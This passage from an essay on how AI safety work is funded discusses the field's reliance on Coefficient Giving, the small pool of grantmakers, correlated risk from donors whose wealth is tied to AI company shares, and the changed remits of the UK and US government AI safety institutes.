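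### One large donor and a few dozen grantmakers

When FTX failed, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) could still help. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety, there is no obvious funder to replace it. People in the field commonly say it supplies well over half of philanthropic AI safety money, and its share in 2025 was about 70%, according to Manifund's figures. At that share, the other funders would have to give about 3.3 times as much to keep the total the same.

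They would also need people to decide where the money goes. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker who now works at the Astralis Foundation, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety. The funders in Manifund's bulletin gave roughly $580 million in 2025, or $10 million to $20 million per grantmaker, and Coefficient Giving plans to give far more in 2026.

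Grantmaking teams are growing quickly. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled over the same period. But Coefficient Giving has had trouble finding good candidates, and an experienced researcher who becomes a grantmaker is no longer available to supervise junior researchers.

A small group of grantmakers may also share blind spots. Kidd told Haimes that MATS drew its mentor selection committee from the experts whom Coefficient Giving consulted. He presented this as one reason MATS survived, and it probably did help MATS choose good mentors. But if those experts all underrate an idea, its inventor could miss out on a grant and fellows could miss the chance to work on it.

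Other funders, such as Longview, look for good projects that Coefficient Giving has missed. Kidd said they find this very hard, which suggests that Coefficient Giving does its job well. He also said that many things that should get funding don't, partly because founders don't know how to reach the right advisers. Coefficient Giving's position also prevents it from funding some kinds of project, however good they are.

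### When donors' wealth comes from AI

New donors would make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, and they are most likely to come from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation has already begun to give. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and many of the company's employees own shares. In late April 2026, forecasters on Manifold, a prediction market, gave Anthropic an 84% chance of listing on a stock exchange by the end of March 2027. A listing would make it much easier for staff to sell shares and give the money away.

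The table shows what each source depends on and what could interrupt it.

| Source of money | What it depends on | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | The fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | A change of mind by the couple; a fall in technology shares |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn's investments; Moskovitz's money | A fall in technology shares; new priorities |
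| OpenAI Foundation | The value of OpenAI | A fall in that value; new priorities |
| Anthropic's founders and staff | The value of Anthropic | A fall in that value; a delay in selling shares |
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Investors and customers | Cost-cutting; reorganisation |
| Government institutes | Public budgets | A new government or remit |

The first five would all suffer in a severe slump in AI. Even the older donors have a stake in the industry, since Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and Moskovitz took part. All five would probably cut back together, so they offer little response diversity.

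Suppose five funders each supply a fifth of a field's money, and each has a 10% chance of halving its grants in a given year. If the funders make cuts independently, the chance that the field loses 30% or more of its money that year is under 1%. If one slump would cause all five to halve their grants together, the field has a 10% chance of losing half its money. The average loss is 5% a year in both cases, but many organisations are much more likely to close at once in the second.

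There is also a good argument for tying safety funding to the value of AI companies. If their value keeps rising because AI is advancing quickly, the field has more money when it needs it most, and if their value falls because progress has slowed, safety work is less urgent. Some donors deliberately invest in AI companies for this reason.

But AI companies could also lose value while AI keeps advancing. A price war might wipe out their profits, or a cheaper rival might take their customers. The risks would remain, but the donors would have less to spend on reducing them. People who lost their jobs in the slump might also have left the field by the time progress sped up again.

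Donors with AI shares, such as those whose fortunes depend on Anthropic, may also be slow to fund a campaign to stop the largest training runs, even when their shares do well. There is no systematic evidence that this happens, and many of these donors joined Anthropic because they worried about AI. Still, a campaign group with five such donors is less secure than one with five unrelated donors, because all five could withhold money for the same reason.

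Donors could reduce the financial risk by selling shares soon after a listing and spreading both their investments and their grants over ten years. But they would miss some gains if AI companies kept growing, and donors who expect the most dangerous period to come before 2030 might prefer to spend sooner.

Such fortunes can change quickly. After FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold its $500 million investment in Anthropic for about $1.3 billion and used the money to help repay creditors.

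### Government institutes

Public money is less exposed to a fall in AI shares but more exposed to politics. The British government created an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre still tests AI models, but its tasks now include protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

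Neither institute closed, so a count of organisations would show no change. Their staff could continue much of their technical work, since testing whether a model can help build a weapon counts as both safety and security. Researchers who studied other harms had more reason to worry about whether their work would continue. Detecting such changes would require a record of what each institute's staff worked on before and after its remit changed.

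Government institutes also lose people to nonprofits. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving calls the UK institute his favourite job to date and says he is leaving for family reasons, to start an alignment organisation in the Bay Area. His move added an independent research group, Resolution, to the field, but it also moved a senior researcher from a taxpayer-funded job to one that depends on the field's largest donor.
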